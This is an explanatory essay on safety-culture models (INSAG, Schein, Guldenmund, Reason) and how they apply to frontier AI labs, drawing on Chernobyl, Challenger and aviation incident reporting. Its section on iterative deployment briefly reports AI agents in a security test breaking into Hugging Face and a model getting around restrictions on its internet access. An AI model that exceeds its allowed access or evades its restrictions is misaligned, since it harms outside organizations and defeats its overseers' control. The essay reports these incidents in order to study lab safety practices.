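# Concepts and models of safety culture, and how they apply to AI labs

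## What is safety culture, and why is it asked about AI labs?

Safety culture is the part of an organization's culture that shapes how its members notice, discuss and act on hazards. Organizational culture is the broader set of assumptions, values and practices that members share and pass on to newcomers. Two chemical plants with the same equipment and rulebook can have different safety cultures. When a gauge reads slightly wrong near the end of a shift, an operator at one plant might stop and call someone, while an operator at the other carries on because everyone does and nothing has gone wrong so far.

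Nuclear engineers and regulators brought the term "safety culture" into use after 1986, and people in aviation, the oil industry and health care took it up. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers have since built several models of it. These models now come up in arguments about frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody designed the main models for such companies, so how well they fit is an open question.

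### Chernobyl and the first use of the term

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could power essential equipment until the standby diesel generators took over. That August, more than 500 experts met in Vienna to hear the Soviet account. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then spent a week writing the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

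INSAG attributed the root cause to the "human element". By the Soviet account, the operators had let the power fall far below the planned level, withdrawn almost all the control rods that restrain the reaction, and switched off safety systems. INSAG also recorded that the test looked like a job for electrical specialists, so staff seem to have given little thought to how it might affect the reactor. They went ahead without formal approval from the station's own safety group. INSAG concluded that formal procedures needed to be supplemented by "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'", a term it did not define. It advised training staff on realistic simulators, auditing plants from inside and outside, and keeping everyone aware that any departure from procedure might matter for safety.

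Six years later, after two Soviet committees had re-examined the accident, INSAG revised its account. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design. In the state the reactor had reached that night, more steam in the cooling water increased the power, which made more steam. The control rods also had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons, so driving a fully withdrawn rod back in to stop the reaction could at first speed it up in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this flaw at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at Leningrad that pointed to weaknesses in the same type of reactor. Some of the rules that the operators had supposedly broken did not exist. For instance, no rule forbade running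 the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat.

INSAG still condemned the operators for changing the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach the planned power level. In 1986 it had looked mainly at the plant, but it now found deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations for nuclear power".

This wider use of the term has some merit. The engineers who knew about the rods and the operators who pulled them out worked in different organizations, and the accident was partly a failure of communication between them. A sceptic could reply that the idea may explain too much, since it explained the accident equally well when the operators were blamed and when the designers were. One detail in INSAG-7 gives some support to both views. Staff had switched off the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's approval, and INSAG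 believed that this had no effect on the accident. It still counted the episode as a sign of poor safety culture, noting that the system had stayed off longer than necessary. So the group could judge conduct separately from its consequences, but it did so without any measurement and already knowing the outcome.

### Three ways to say what it is

INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also called INSAG-4. The report defines it as the traits and attitudes of an organization and its people that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance" as "an overriding priority".

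This defines a culture by what it achieves and sets two conditions. Safety has to come before output and schedule where they conflict. Each issue must also get attention in proportion to its significance, so somebody has to know how significant it is. At a reactor, safety analysis is supposed to supply that knowledge. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of advice to the US aviation regulator, complicates the first condition by pointing out that an airline that wanted perfect safety would never fly. It also quotes Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa, as saying that safety "should never be a priority. It should be a prerequisite."

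INSAG described safety culture as "attitudinal as well as structural", so it includes budgets, reporting lines and bonuses along with habits of mind. Managers should not reward output at the expense of safety or punish errors in a way that teaches people to hide them. INSAG expected managers everywhere to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions, including more than a hundred for companies that run plants. One of the better questions is what an operator would do if he reached a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake.

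The second definition comes from *Organising for Safety*, a 1993 report by a study group of the UK's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. As quoted in *Safety culture*, on the ergonomist's website Human Factors 101, the report defines safety culture as the "product of individual and group values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies, and patterns of behaviour". Together, these determine how committed an organization is to managing health and safety, and how and how well it does so.

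INSAG treated safety culture as something an organization can lack, and in 1992 it wrote of a "lack of safety culture" in the Soviet industry. Under the British definition, every organization has a safety culture, but the kind varies. That definition also includes competence, so a team of conscientious people who don't know how to test their equipment has a weakness in its safety culture. The British group described a positive safety culture separately, as one in which people communicate on the basis of mutual trust, agree that safety is important and have confidence that preventive measures work. Such confidence is a good sign if the measures do work, but it looks more like complacency when nobody has yet shown that they do.

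The third approach is to list traits. Nuclear bodies had issued guidance with similar aims but different structures, and organizations struggled to comply with all of it. The IAEA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two industry associations agreed to align their models. Workshops in 2016 and 2017 led to the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document rather than an official standard. It lists ten traits, divided into 43 attributes.

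| Trait | What people do where the culture is healthy |
|---|---|
| Leader responsibility | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and how they behave |
| Individual responsibility | Everyone knows the standards, meets them and feels personally accountable |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff look for problems systematically, evaluate them fully and fix them promptly, according to their significance |
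| Decision-making | Decisions follow a rigorous process, it is clear who is responsible, and leaders support cautious choices |
| Work planning | Staff plan and control their work so that it stays safe |
| Continuous learning | The organization values learning, and people seek out ways to improve |
| Raising concerns | Staff can report a safety concern without fear of retaliation |
| Communication | Leaders speak of safety often and explain the reasons for decisions |
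| Respectful work environment | People trust each other, and managers invite and consider differing opinions |
| Questioning attitude | Staff watch for anomalies and assumptions, and treat small problems as possible warnings |

Versions of the list are used in more than one industry. According to the National Academies, it modestly rewords an earlier policy statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the safety office of the US aviation regulator based its 2023 staff survey on the list. An assessor can turn each trait into a question, which is hard to do with a phrase like "overriding priority".

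The list doesn't weight the traits. A company might do well on nine of them and badly on raising concerns, and the model gives no way to judge whether that is a good result or a disaster. Traits can also conflict. Individual responsibility includes rigorous adherence to standards, while a questioning attitude may lead someone to doubt the standard, as in the earlier problem of the operator and the mistaken step. A deeper difficulty is that the traits mostly describe conduct that an observer could see or staff could report in a questionnaire, whereas culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", as Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, said around the model's publication. The models differ on whether one can infer what people do without thinking from that kind of evidence.

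### What a frontier AI lab is

A frontier AI lab does several jobs that INSAG assigned to separate organizations. Researchers look for better ways to build models, often by trying ideas on small ones first. Engineers then carry out a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers that make up a model until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse some of them, and work as an agent, which means using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Product teams turn the result into chat assistants, coding tools and paid access for other companies' software. The income helps pay for the next training run.

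Several teams share the safety work. Some study alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what its makers intend. Others test models before release, checking, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. Others build filters and watch for misuse once customers have the product. Safety staff often come from the same research field as the colleagues who build the models, and they need the same scarce chips.

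Outsiders see some of this through two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A system card is the safety report a lab publishes with a model, describing the tests, their results and the safeguards. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the lab writes both documents, and its executives decide whether the results allow a release.

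INSAG offered little guidance for organizations of this kind. It treated research and design bodies as suppliers that hand their results to a plant operator, which is formally responsible for safety. The appendix to the 1991 IAEA report has only eight questions for research organizations, but several would suit a team of model testers. Do researchers point out the limitations of their results? Do they know how others will use their data in a safety analysis, including for conditions they never tested? How does someone report a finding that overturns an earlier analysis, and where can they appeal if the first report leads nowhere? In an AI lab, the executive who hears that appeal may also have promised a launch date.

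In 2026, the conduct behind the labs' documents became a public matter. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents in their security evaluations had broken into outside organizations' systems, David Robinson resigned from a lab, and California filed a lawsuit related to a lab's conduct. After a breach, investigators can usually establish which safeguard failed, but it is harder to find out whether anyone inside had noticed the weakness beforehand, whether they told anyone, and what happened next. INSAG found such a case in 1992, when it learned that engineers had known about the flaw in the control rods for three years before the Chernobyl explosion. A system card is a poor guide to these questions because the lab's own employees write it.

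An investigator would start with different questions depending on which model of safety culture they used. Suppose a tester finds, four days before launch, that a new AI model will help with an attack that the previous one refused to help with, and the launch goes ahead on schedule. A follower of Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist, would want to know what the people in the launch meeting assumed without saying so, perhaps that they could always patch a released model later. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, was concerned with the information an organization gathers, so his follower would look for earlier near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and ask whether anyone had collected reports of them. The sociologist Ron Westrum focused on how information travels, so his follower would ask whether the tester's result reached the person who could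 stop the launch, and how that person treated the tester.

A maturity ladder places organizations at stages of safety culture, from worst to best. An assessor using one would ask what stage the lab has reached, and in particular whether it looks for safety problems or acts only after harm. Safety climate researchers would survey staff on how much safety currently matters in their workplace. A survey is the cheapest of these methods and produces a number, but the National Academies warn that it captures only the surface of a culture at one moment.

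## What do Schein's three levels of culture show in an AI lab?

Edgar Schein, an MIT professor who advised companies for decades, defined culture in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (first published in 1985) as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group shares. The group learns these assumptions as it copes with problems of external adaptation, which means surviving among customers, rivals and regulators, and internal integration, which means getting its members to work together. Once a solution has worked well enough, the group treats it as valid and teaches it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel about such problems.

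Suppose a young software company ships a program with a known fault, fixes it overnight and loses no customers. Somebody probably had to argue for doing this the first time, but by the fiftieth time few people remember the argument. A newcomer who asks hears that this is how people make software, and soon gives the next newcomer the same answer. Schein would now call the belief a basic assumption, because members no longer hold it as an opinion they might give up and find it hard to imagine working any other way.

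The words "well enough" matter for safety because a practice that leads to disaster once in 500 uses works nearly every time, so a group can learn it thoroughly before anyone sees the harm.

### Three levels, and how to get to the bottom one

Schein divided culture into three levels, with basic assumptions the deepest. Artifacts, at the surface, include anything an observer can see or hear. The National Academies mention dress codes, office layout, how people settle conflicts and how they get ahead. Espoused values, the middle level, are the beliefs an organization expresses in mission statements, policies and speeches. The organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whom the National Academies quote, add that culture consists of practices as much as states of mind. They consider artifacts the easiest part to change and assumptions the hardest.

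One document can belong to two levels. A lab's safety framework is an artifact because anyone can read it, and its promises are espoused values. A reader can't tell from either what people in a launch meeting take for granted.

Schein warned that artifacts are easy to see and hard to interpret, and gave a mistake of his own as an example. In the 1960s he began advising Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker whose senior managers constantly interrupted each other in meetings. He told them to listen better. They thanked him but kept interrupting. He eventually realized that these engineers didn't trust anyone, however senior, to judge their own ideas, so they acted on an idea only if it held up in argument. He then stopped correcting their manners and started writing half-finished ideas on a flip chart so they wouldn't get lost, which the managers found much more useful.

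He later turned this kind of detective work into a procedure for a group of employees and an outside facilitator:

1. The group picks a concrete problem that the organization wants to solve, since "describe your culture" is too vague a task.
2. Members list artifacts. Recent arrivals are especially helpful because they still notice what surprised them.
3. Members list espoused values, usually by explaining why the organization does the things on the first list.
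4. The group looks for places where the two lists conflict. A company might say it values teamwork, for instance, while paying bonuses only to individuals.
5. Someone proposes an assumption that would explain the conflict, such as a belief that only individuals can be held to account. The group accepts, corrects or rejects it, and checks it against other artifacts.

The outsider notices what members find too obvious to mention, and the members correct the outsider's unfounded interpretations. Schein distrusted questionnaires as a way to uncover assumptions because the person writing one doesn't know in advance which assumptions to ask about, and the answers mostly repeat espoused values.

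### How leaders embed assumptions

Schein listed six main ways leaders embed assumptions, often without meaning to: what they regularly measure and pay attention to, how they react to crises, what they fund, how they behave and coach people, what they reward with pay or status, and whom they hire, promote and push out. He ranked organization charts, procedures, company stories and formal statements of philosophy lower, and thought they reinforce a culture only if they agree with what leaders do. By this ranking, a lab's budget for safety testing is better evidence of its culture than its safety framework is.

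In a handbook chapter on safety culture, Teemu Reiman and Carl Rollenhagen (2017) describe an example of this from nuclear power that spans decades. Yanosuke Hirai, vice president of the Japanese utility Tohoku Electric from 1960 to 1975, insisted on protection against natural disasters. While planning its Onagawa plant, the company studied old records and interviewed local people about tsunamis. The average height was about 3 metres, and the company built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. It kept studying tsunamis after Hirai left, and raised its estimate of their height to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. The tsunami of March 2011 reached 14.3 metres at Onagawa, and all three reactors shut down safely.

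The story is encouraging, but the margin was half a metre. If the wave had been slightly higher, investigators might well have asked why the company had been satisfied with 14.8 metres.

The clearest public evidence about funding at AI labs concerns computing power. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment, its team for working out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. In 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and co-leader Ilya Sutskever had left. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts these events and concludes that the best explanation is that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

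That conclusion infers an underlying belief from a broken promise, as Schein's method does, but without checking the inference. Leike could also have been left short of chips because executives believed that safety research would go better inside other teams, or that taking chips away from customers would lose the company the income that pays for all its research.

Departures are just as hard to interpret. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. Staff may have learned that the company takes security seriously, or that safety researchers should keep quiet. Finding out which would require talking to the people who stayed.

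### Guldenmund's version for safety

Schein's model describes culture in general. Frank Guldenmund, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, adapted it to safety in *The nature of safety culture* (2000), a review of theory and research. He defined safety culture as the aspects of an organization's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour related to increasing or decreasing risk.

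Guldenmund kept three layers. The outer layer contains artifacts specific to safety, such as inspection reports, protective equipment and posters. The middle layer contains espoused values and attitudes, which he grouped by whether they concern hardware, software (meaning procedures and similar arrangements), people or risks. The core consists of basic assumptions about matters like truth, time and human nature, which need not be about safety.

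In an AI lab, the outer layer would include system cards and incident reports. For the middle layer, an assessor could ask whether engineers trust the sandbox (the closed environment in which they test a model) and take the safety framework seriously, how they regard a colleague who delays a launch, and whether they treat an agent's odd behaviour in a test as a danger or a bug. The core might contain a belief that a quick experiment settles a question better than a long analysis. This belief has probably served machine learning researchers well, but it also affects how they treat hazards that they can't safely try out. An assessor who asked only about safety would miss it, because it is a belief about how to find things out.

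### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing systems in steps and improving safeguards as problems appear. An early example was GPT-2, a text generator that the company worried people would misuse. In 2019, OpenAI published small versions first and released the largest nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The reasoning was sensible, since nobody could foresee every use of such a system and it seemed better to find the problems while the systems were still weak.

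On 3 October 2026, David Robinson attacked the approach in an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The essay and the company's reply contain enough material to try out Schein's steps.

The first artifact is the pattern of work. Robinson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), writes that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He describes a company that sprints from one launch to the next. In three and a half years, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to an extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter. Other artifacts count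 in OpenAI's favour. The company paused some training of its latest models while it strengthened safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports. It also shelved a model that had failed its own safety tests, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI stated its espoused values in its reply to reporters. It said it makes sure its models don't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

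To keep that promise, OpenAI has to know the limit of what it can manage before a model exceeds it. But in July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another case, a model got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI seems to have discovered its limit by exceeding it, and it then paused the training.

Sensible people might mean the promise and still work this way if they believed, for example, that problems first appear when they are small enough to survive and there is still time to fix them. Mint quotes Robinson saying something close to this, that the company's approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He adds that his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices.

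Schein's account of how assumptions form fits this history well. In the WBOI radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots". When a chatbot misbehaved, it usually just gave a bad answer, and engineers could add a filter or retrain the model. Robinson wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He must have joined around the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so most of his colleagues probably arrived after the approach had made the company famous and learned it without experiencing the earlier doubts.

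A record of 12 launches is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose none of the launches led to a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk of one. At 95 percent confidence, the record would still be compatible with a risk as high as 22 percent per launch, because at that risk the chance of 12 launches without a catastrophe is about 5 percent (0.78^12). There is no reason to think the true risk was that high. The evidence is even weaker if each model is more capable than the last.

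People who had worked on the approach disagreed about Robinson's criticism, in posts that Mowshowitz collected. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, regretted helping to spread the idea. He thought it might have made sense briefly in the era of GPT-3, a model from 2020. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it and called iterative deployment "a massive success". Roon wrote that if the company had now learned that scaling much further was too dangerous, it had learned this through iterative deployment.

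Brundage then qualified his regret. He had no problem with getting real-world experience, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. He thought the term had given people a "license to sloppiness".

roon has a point, since some problems do show up only in use. But if a safe release confirms the approach and a dangerous one counts as a lesson learned through it, it's hard to see what could ever count against it. The crux is whether the company, and everyone else, can recover from the failure that provides the next lesson. Robinson doubts this, and roon's reply doesn't address it.

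In Schein's terms, roon might be defending a basic assumption or just stating a considered opinion. In another post in the same collection, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices good enough for the models of a year earlier were no longer sufficient, which suggests that not everyone at the company shares the assumption. If employees argue about a belief in public, some of them under their own names, it is not a basic assumption, or is no longer one.

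### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A second artifact is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had removed the pledge from a new version of the policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become more dangerous if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

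The old pledge was an espoused value, and the decision to delete it is an artifact. One explanation is that people at Anthropic had always taken it for granted that the company must stay at the frontier, so they would have dropped the pledge whenever it threatened that position. Another is that they meant the pledge, expected other labs to make similar ones, and changed their minds when this didn't happen. The revision may have made the company's culture harder to study by Schein's method. If Anthropic was never going to stop alone, its policy now matches its intentions more closely, and an observer has one less conflict between stated values and behavior to learn from. The revised policy may be more honest, but it is also a weaker commitment.

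Insiders' statements don't settle the matter. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same month and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he didn't give a specific reason for leaving, so it would be a mistake to tie his letter to the pledge.

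Constantin reports that later in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan. This fits a belief that restraint works only if rivals share it, which would also explain the change in February. But a company that never intended to stop alone could make the same appeal. A better test would come if Anthropic had a clear lead while its safeguards were inadequate, because its own reason for carrying on would no longer apply.

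### Too many assumptions fit

The OpenAI case has the same difficulty. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so releasing products to learn from them can't fully explain the gap between what OpenAI promised and what happened. At least four beliefs or circumstances could account for that gap.

| Possible explanation | What else it would explain | How an investigator with access could check |
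|---|---|---|
| Staff assume that problems appear while they are still small and fixable | Guardrails that improve after each incident | Ask what kind of failure would make them give up trial and error |
| Staff assume that the danger lies in what customers receive | Detailed safety reports at launch, but failures of control during internal tests | Compare who can stop a launch with who can stop a test or a training run |
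| Staff assume that a rival will get there first if they wait | The sprints between launches, and Altman's support for a slowdown across the industry | See whether the rush eases when no rival is close |
| Staff share no such assumption, but those with doubts lack time or power | Achiam's agreement with Robinson | Ask people privately about launches that worried them |

The last row describes a problem of workload or authority, which an investigator looking for hidden beliefs could easily miss. Robinson's experience gives this explanation some support. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed and fought to fundamentally change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. More than one explanation could be right, especially if researchers, security engineers and executives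 take different things for granted.

What a lab should do depends on the explanation. If staff believe that problems always start small, they might benefit from working with people who have investigated air crashes. If they think danger begins at release, the lab could require the same approval for a risky internal test as for a launch. Neither measure would help much if the people with doubts can't stop anything.

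Investigators have disagreed in this way even with far more evidence. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed during a launch in unusually cold weather. Engineers and managers had discussed the cold in a teleconference the night before and then decided to launch. As Reiman and Rollenhagen recount, the presidential commission found numerous broken rules at NASA and accused the agency of letting cost and schedule override safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in a study published ten years later, concluded that most of what staff did was normal by NASA's standards at the time. In her account, they still put safety first and experienced the schedule as a heavy workload rather than a trade-off with safety. Over the years they had accepted one small deviation after another, until the warning signs seemed routine.

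If the commission was right, NASA needed managers who would put safety ahead of the schedule. In Vaughan's account, staff already believed they were doing that, so telling them to do it would have achieved little.

Outsiders who study AI labs have less evidence than either Vaughan or the commission had. They see launches, policies, resignation letters and press statements, and some also talk to employees. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, yet says that many people there expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. If he is right, their attitude is close to the optimism Robinson describes at OpenAI, but this is one writer's impression from an unknown number of conversations. Robinson saw far more of OpenAI as an employee, and his essay describes what his colleagues took for granted. It is about as close as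 the public record gets to the last step of Schein's procedure, though Schein wanted a group of those colleagues present to say whether the description was right.

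## What makes up Reason's informed culture?

Schein's procedure depends on insiders telling an outsider whether he has understood them. James Reason started instead from practices, which he believed managers could engineer ("Engineering a Safety Culture," in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, 1997).

A safe organization has few accidents to learn from, so its members may forget to be afraid. Reason thought the best remedy, and perhaps the only one, was to keep collecting information about incidents, near misses and the state of the organization's defences. He called the result an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what determines its safety.

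Reason was concerned with organizational accidents, the rare disasters in which several defences fail together, more than with everyday injuries. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argued that culture matters more for these disasters because it reaches every part of an organization and so can open gaps in several defences at once. Suppose the people who test an AI lab's agents, those who monitor them and those who secure the network all assume that the sandbox will hold. If they are wrong, the same mistaken belief weakens all three safeguards.

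An informed culture depends on four others. In a reporting culture, staff are willing to report their errors and near misses. They won't do this if managers punish honest mistakes, so the organization also needs a just culture. In a flexible culture, the people who understand the problem can take charge in dangerous moments, whatever their rank. In a learning culture, the organization draws the right conclusions from its information and carries out reforms.

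Trust makes it possible for staff to report problems, but reporting alone doesn't lead to reform. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, based its idea of safety culture on Reason's. According to the National Academies, officials in the FAA's safety office interpreted a 2023 staff survey as evidence of strong reporting and just cultures. They thought the office needed to get better at sharing lessons and acting on them, and they weren't sure how flexible a body bound by statute could be. Only 37 percent of staff responded, and people too nervous to speak up may also have been too nervous to answer the survey.

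### How US pilots report their own mistakes

People have good reasons to keep quiet about a near miss. Reporting is extra work, may change nothing, and could get them or a colleague into trouble. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976 to get around these obstacles.

Imagine a pilot who mishears an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude, without hurting anyone. She sends a report to NASA, which has no power to punish her. The FAA does have that power, but it treats her report as a sign of a constructive attitude. It may still find that she broke a rule. Under the terms Reason quoted, however, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

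- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the case involves no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years
- she filed the report within ten days.

NASA's analysts phone her to confirm that they have the report, remove the details that could identify her, and destroy the original. If she reported anonymously, the analysts couldn't ask follow-up questions, and some managers would dismiss her report as the work of a troublemaker. If her report reveals a continuing hazard, such as an incorrect chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It also publishes lessons in a newsletter, so pilots can see that somebody reads what they send. Reports rose from about 400 a month early on to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s.

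The immunity is fairly narrow. It does not cover pilots who crash or who break a rule on purpose. By giving up a few penalties, the FAA learns about mistakes it would otherwise seldom hear of.

A rise in reports suggests that people trust the system, but it doesn't show that flying has become safer. Reason cited a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up study, after people were trained to recognize critical incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety measures in several industries. The reviewers concluded that the effects on organizational learning were so hard to separate from other influences that hardly anyone could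 demonstrate them. Very safe industries also have too few serious accidents for a reduction to be detectable.

### How to decide who deserves blame

Reason opposed a general amnesty for unsafe acts. He thought staff would find it unjust, since they usually know who habitually bends the rules. But he estimated that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

To help identify the others, he borrowed the substitution test from Neil Johnston, who had written about blame in aviation. An investigator imagines replacing the person who made the mistake with someone from the same line of work who has similar qualifications and experience and sees events as they looked at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual only hides a weakness in the system. The investigator can also ask the person's colleagues whether they are sure they wouldn't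 have made the same mistake.

The test is one step in a decision tree, which an investigator applies separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a narrow escape:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorized drug or alcohol? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they were treating an illness.
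3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be a reckless violation. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Does the person pass the substitution test? If not, the investigator looks for deficiencies in training, selection or experience. If there are some, the system induced the error. If there are none, it may be negligence.
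5. Does a person who passes the test have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but someone with such a history may need training or a different job.

For example, a technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He would fail the substitution test, because a properly trained technician would have done the work differently. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately, so under the fourth question his mistake counts as an error induced by the system.

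Reason treated only sabotage and the use of drink or drugs without a medical excuse as clearly blameworthy. He placed errors made while on medication, both kinds of violation and possible negligence in a grey area that needs careful judgement. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), from Network Rail, the company that runs most of Britain's rail network, uses similar tests and recommends actions for the person's manager as well as the person.

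The answers to the tree's questions depend on who applies it, even though it looks mechanical. For example, managers who wrote a procedure are likely to find it intelligible. Reason suggested that a jury of the person's peers help answer such questions, and he asked companies whether staff had any right of appeal.

### Who takes charge on an aircraft carrier

The idea of a flexible culture comes largely from studies of high-reliability organizations, which do complex and dangerous work under time pressure and go many years with almost no catastrophic failures. Researchers at Berkeley studied organizations including air traffic control and a US Navy aircraft carrier. Reason drew on an account by two of these researchers, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini.

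On a routine day, an aircraft carrier is a strict hierarchy with a written procedure for almost everything. When some 70 of its 90 aircraft are flying missions, authority passes to whoever knows the job best. Chiefs, who are senior non-commissioned officers, advise commanders and direct lieutenants who outrank them. People negotiate, sometimes heatedly, and keep asking each other how things are going. When the pace slows, they return to the formal hierarchy. Air traffic controllers make a similar shift when the wind changes and they have to reroute planes for several airports. Colleagues gather round the busiest screens, and the most experienced controllers lead the decisions even if a supervisor is present.

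Karl Weick explained that this doesn't end in chaos because the organization first trains people, during disciplined routine operations, to start from the same assumptions. Their decisions then still fit together when they act on their own.

These organizations also discourage trial and error wherever a small mistake could escalate, and they review errors immediately. Reason (2000) described these organizations as constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure. By contrast, Robinson described trial and error at OpenAI.

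The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that had already succeeded, so their studies can't show how many failed organizations had the same habits. Reason also noted that the organizations were military or had many key people with military backgrounds. A lab that recruits researchers for their independent thinking may find these organizations' discipline harder to copy than their informality.

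### Why reports can change nothing

Reason divided learning into observing, reflecting, creating and acting, and expected most of the trouble to come at the last stage. Reading a report takes a manager little effort, but a reform costs money, may delay other work and has to compete with tasks that have deadlines, while nobody knows when the disaster it might prevent would happen. He recalled a man from Barings, a bank that had collapsed, saying ruefully that there always seemed to be something more pressing to do.

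Reason's questions for a manager who thinks all four parts are in place are largely about money and power. He asks how many levels of management separate the chief executive from the person who analyses safety information, what that person's budget is, and whether people see a safety job as a good career move or as somewhere to put colleagues whose careers are over.

### Reporting at AI labs

AI labs have some arrangements for handling incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the campaign group's survey of AI companies, OpenAI said it had incident response programs across key areas and was improving its procedures for AI safety incidents. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorized access to models,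 and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how this sharing works in practice, and none of the three categories clearly covers a near miss caused by a lab's own staff.

All of this is weak evidence of whether an engineer who set up a sandbox badly would admit it. The number of near misses staff report, and what happened to the people who reported them, would be better evidence.

Governments have mostly asked companies for reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, identified gaps in their rules. Officials in California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between companies.

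Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious cases. Kara also recommends making agents easier to trace, specifying the data that labs must keep, and checking that labs carry out repairs. The brief suggests trying safe harbor arrangements, which protect those who report, to encourage early and candid reports.

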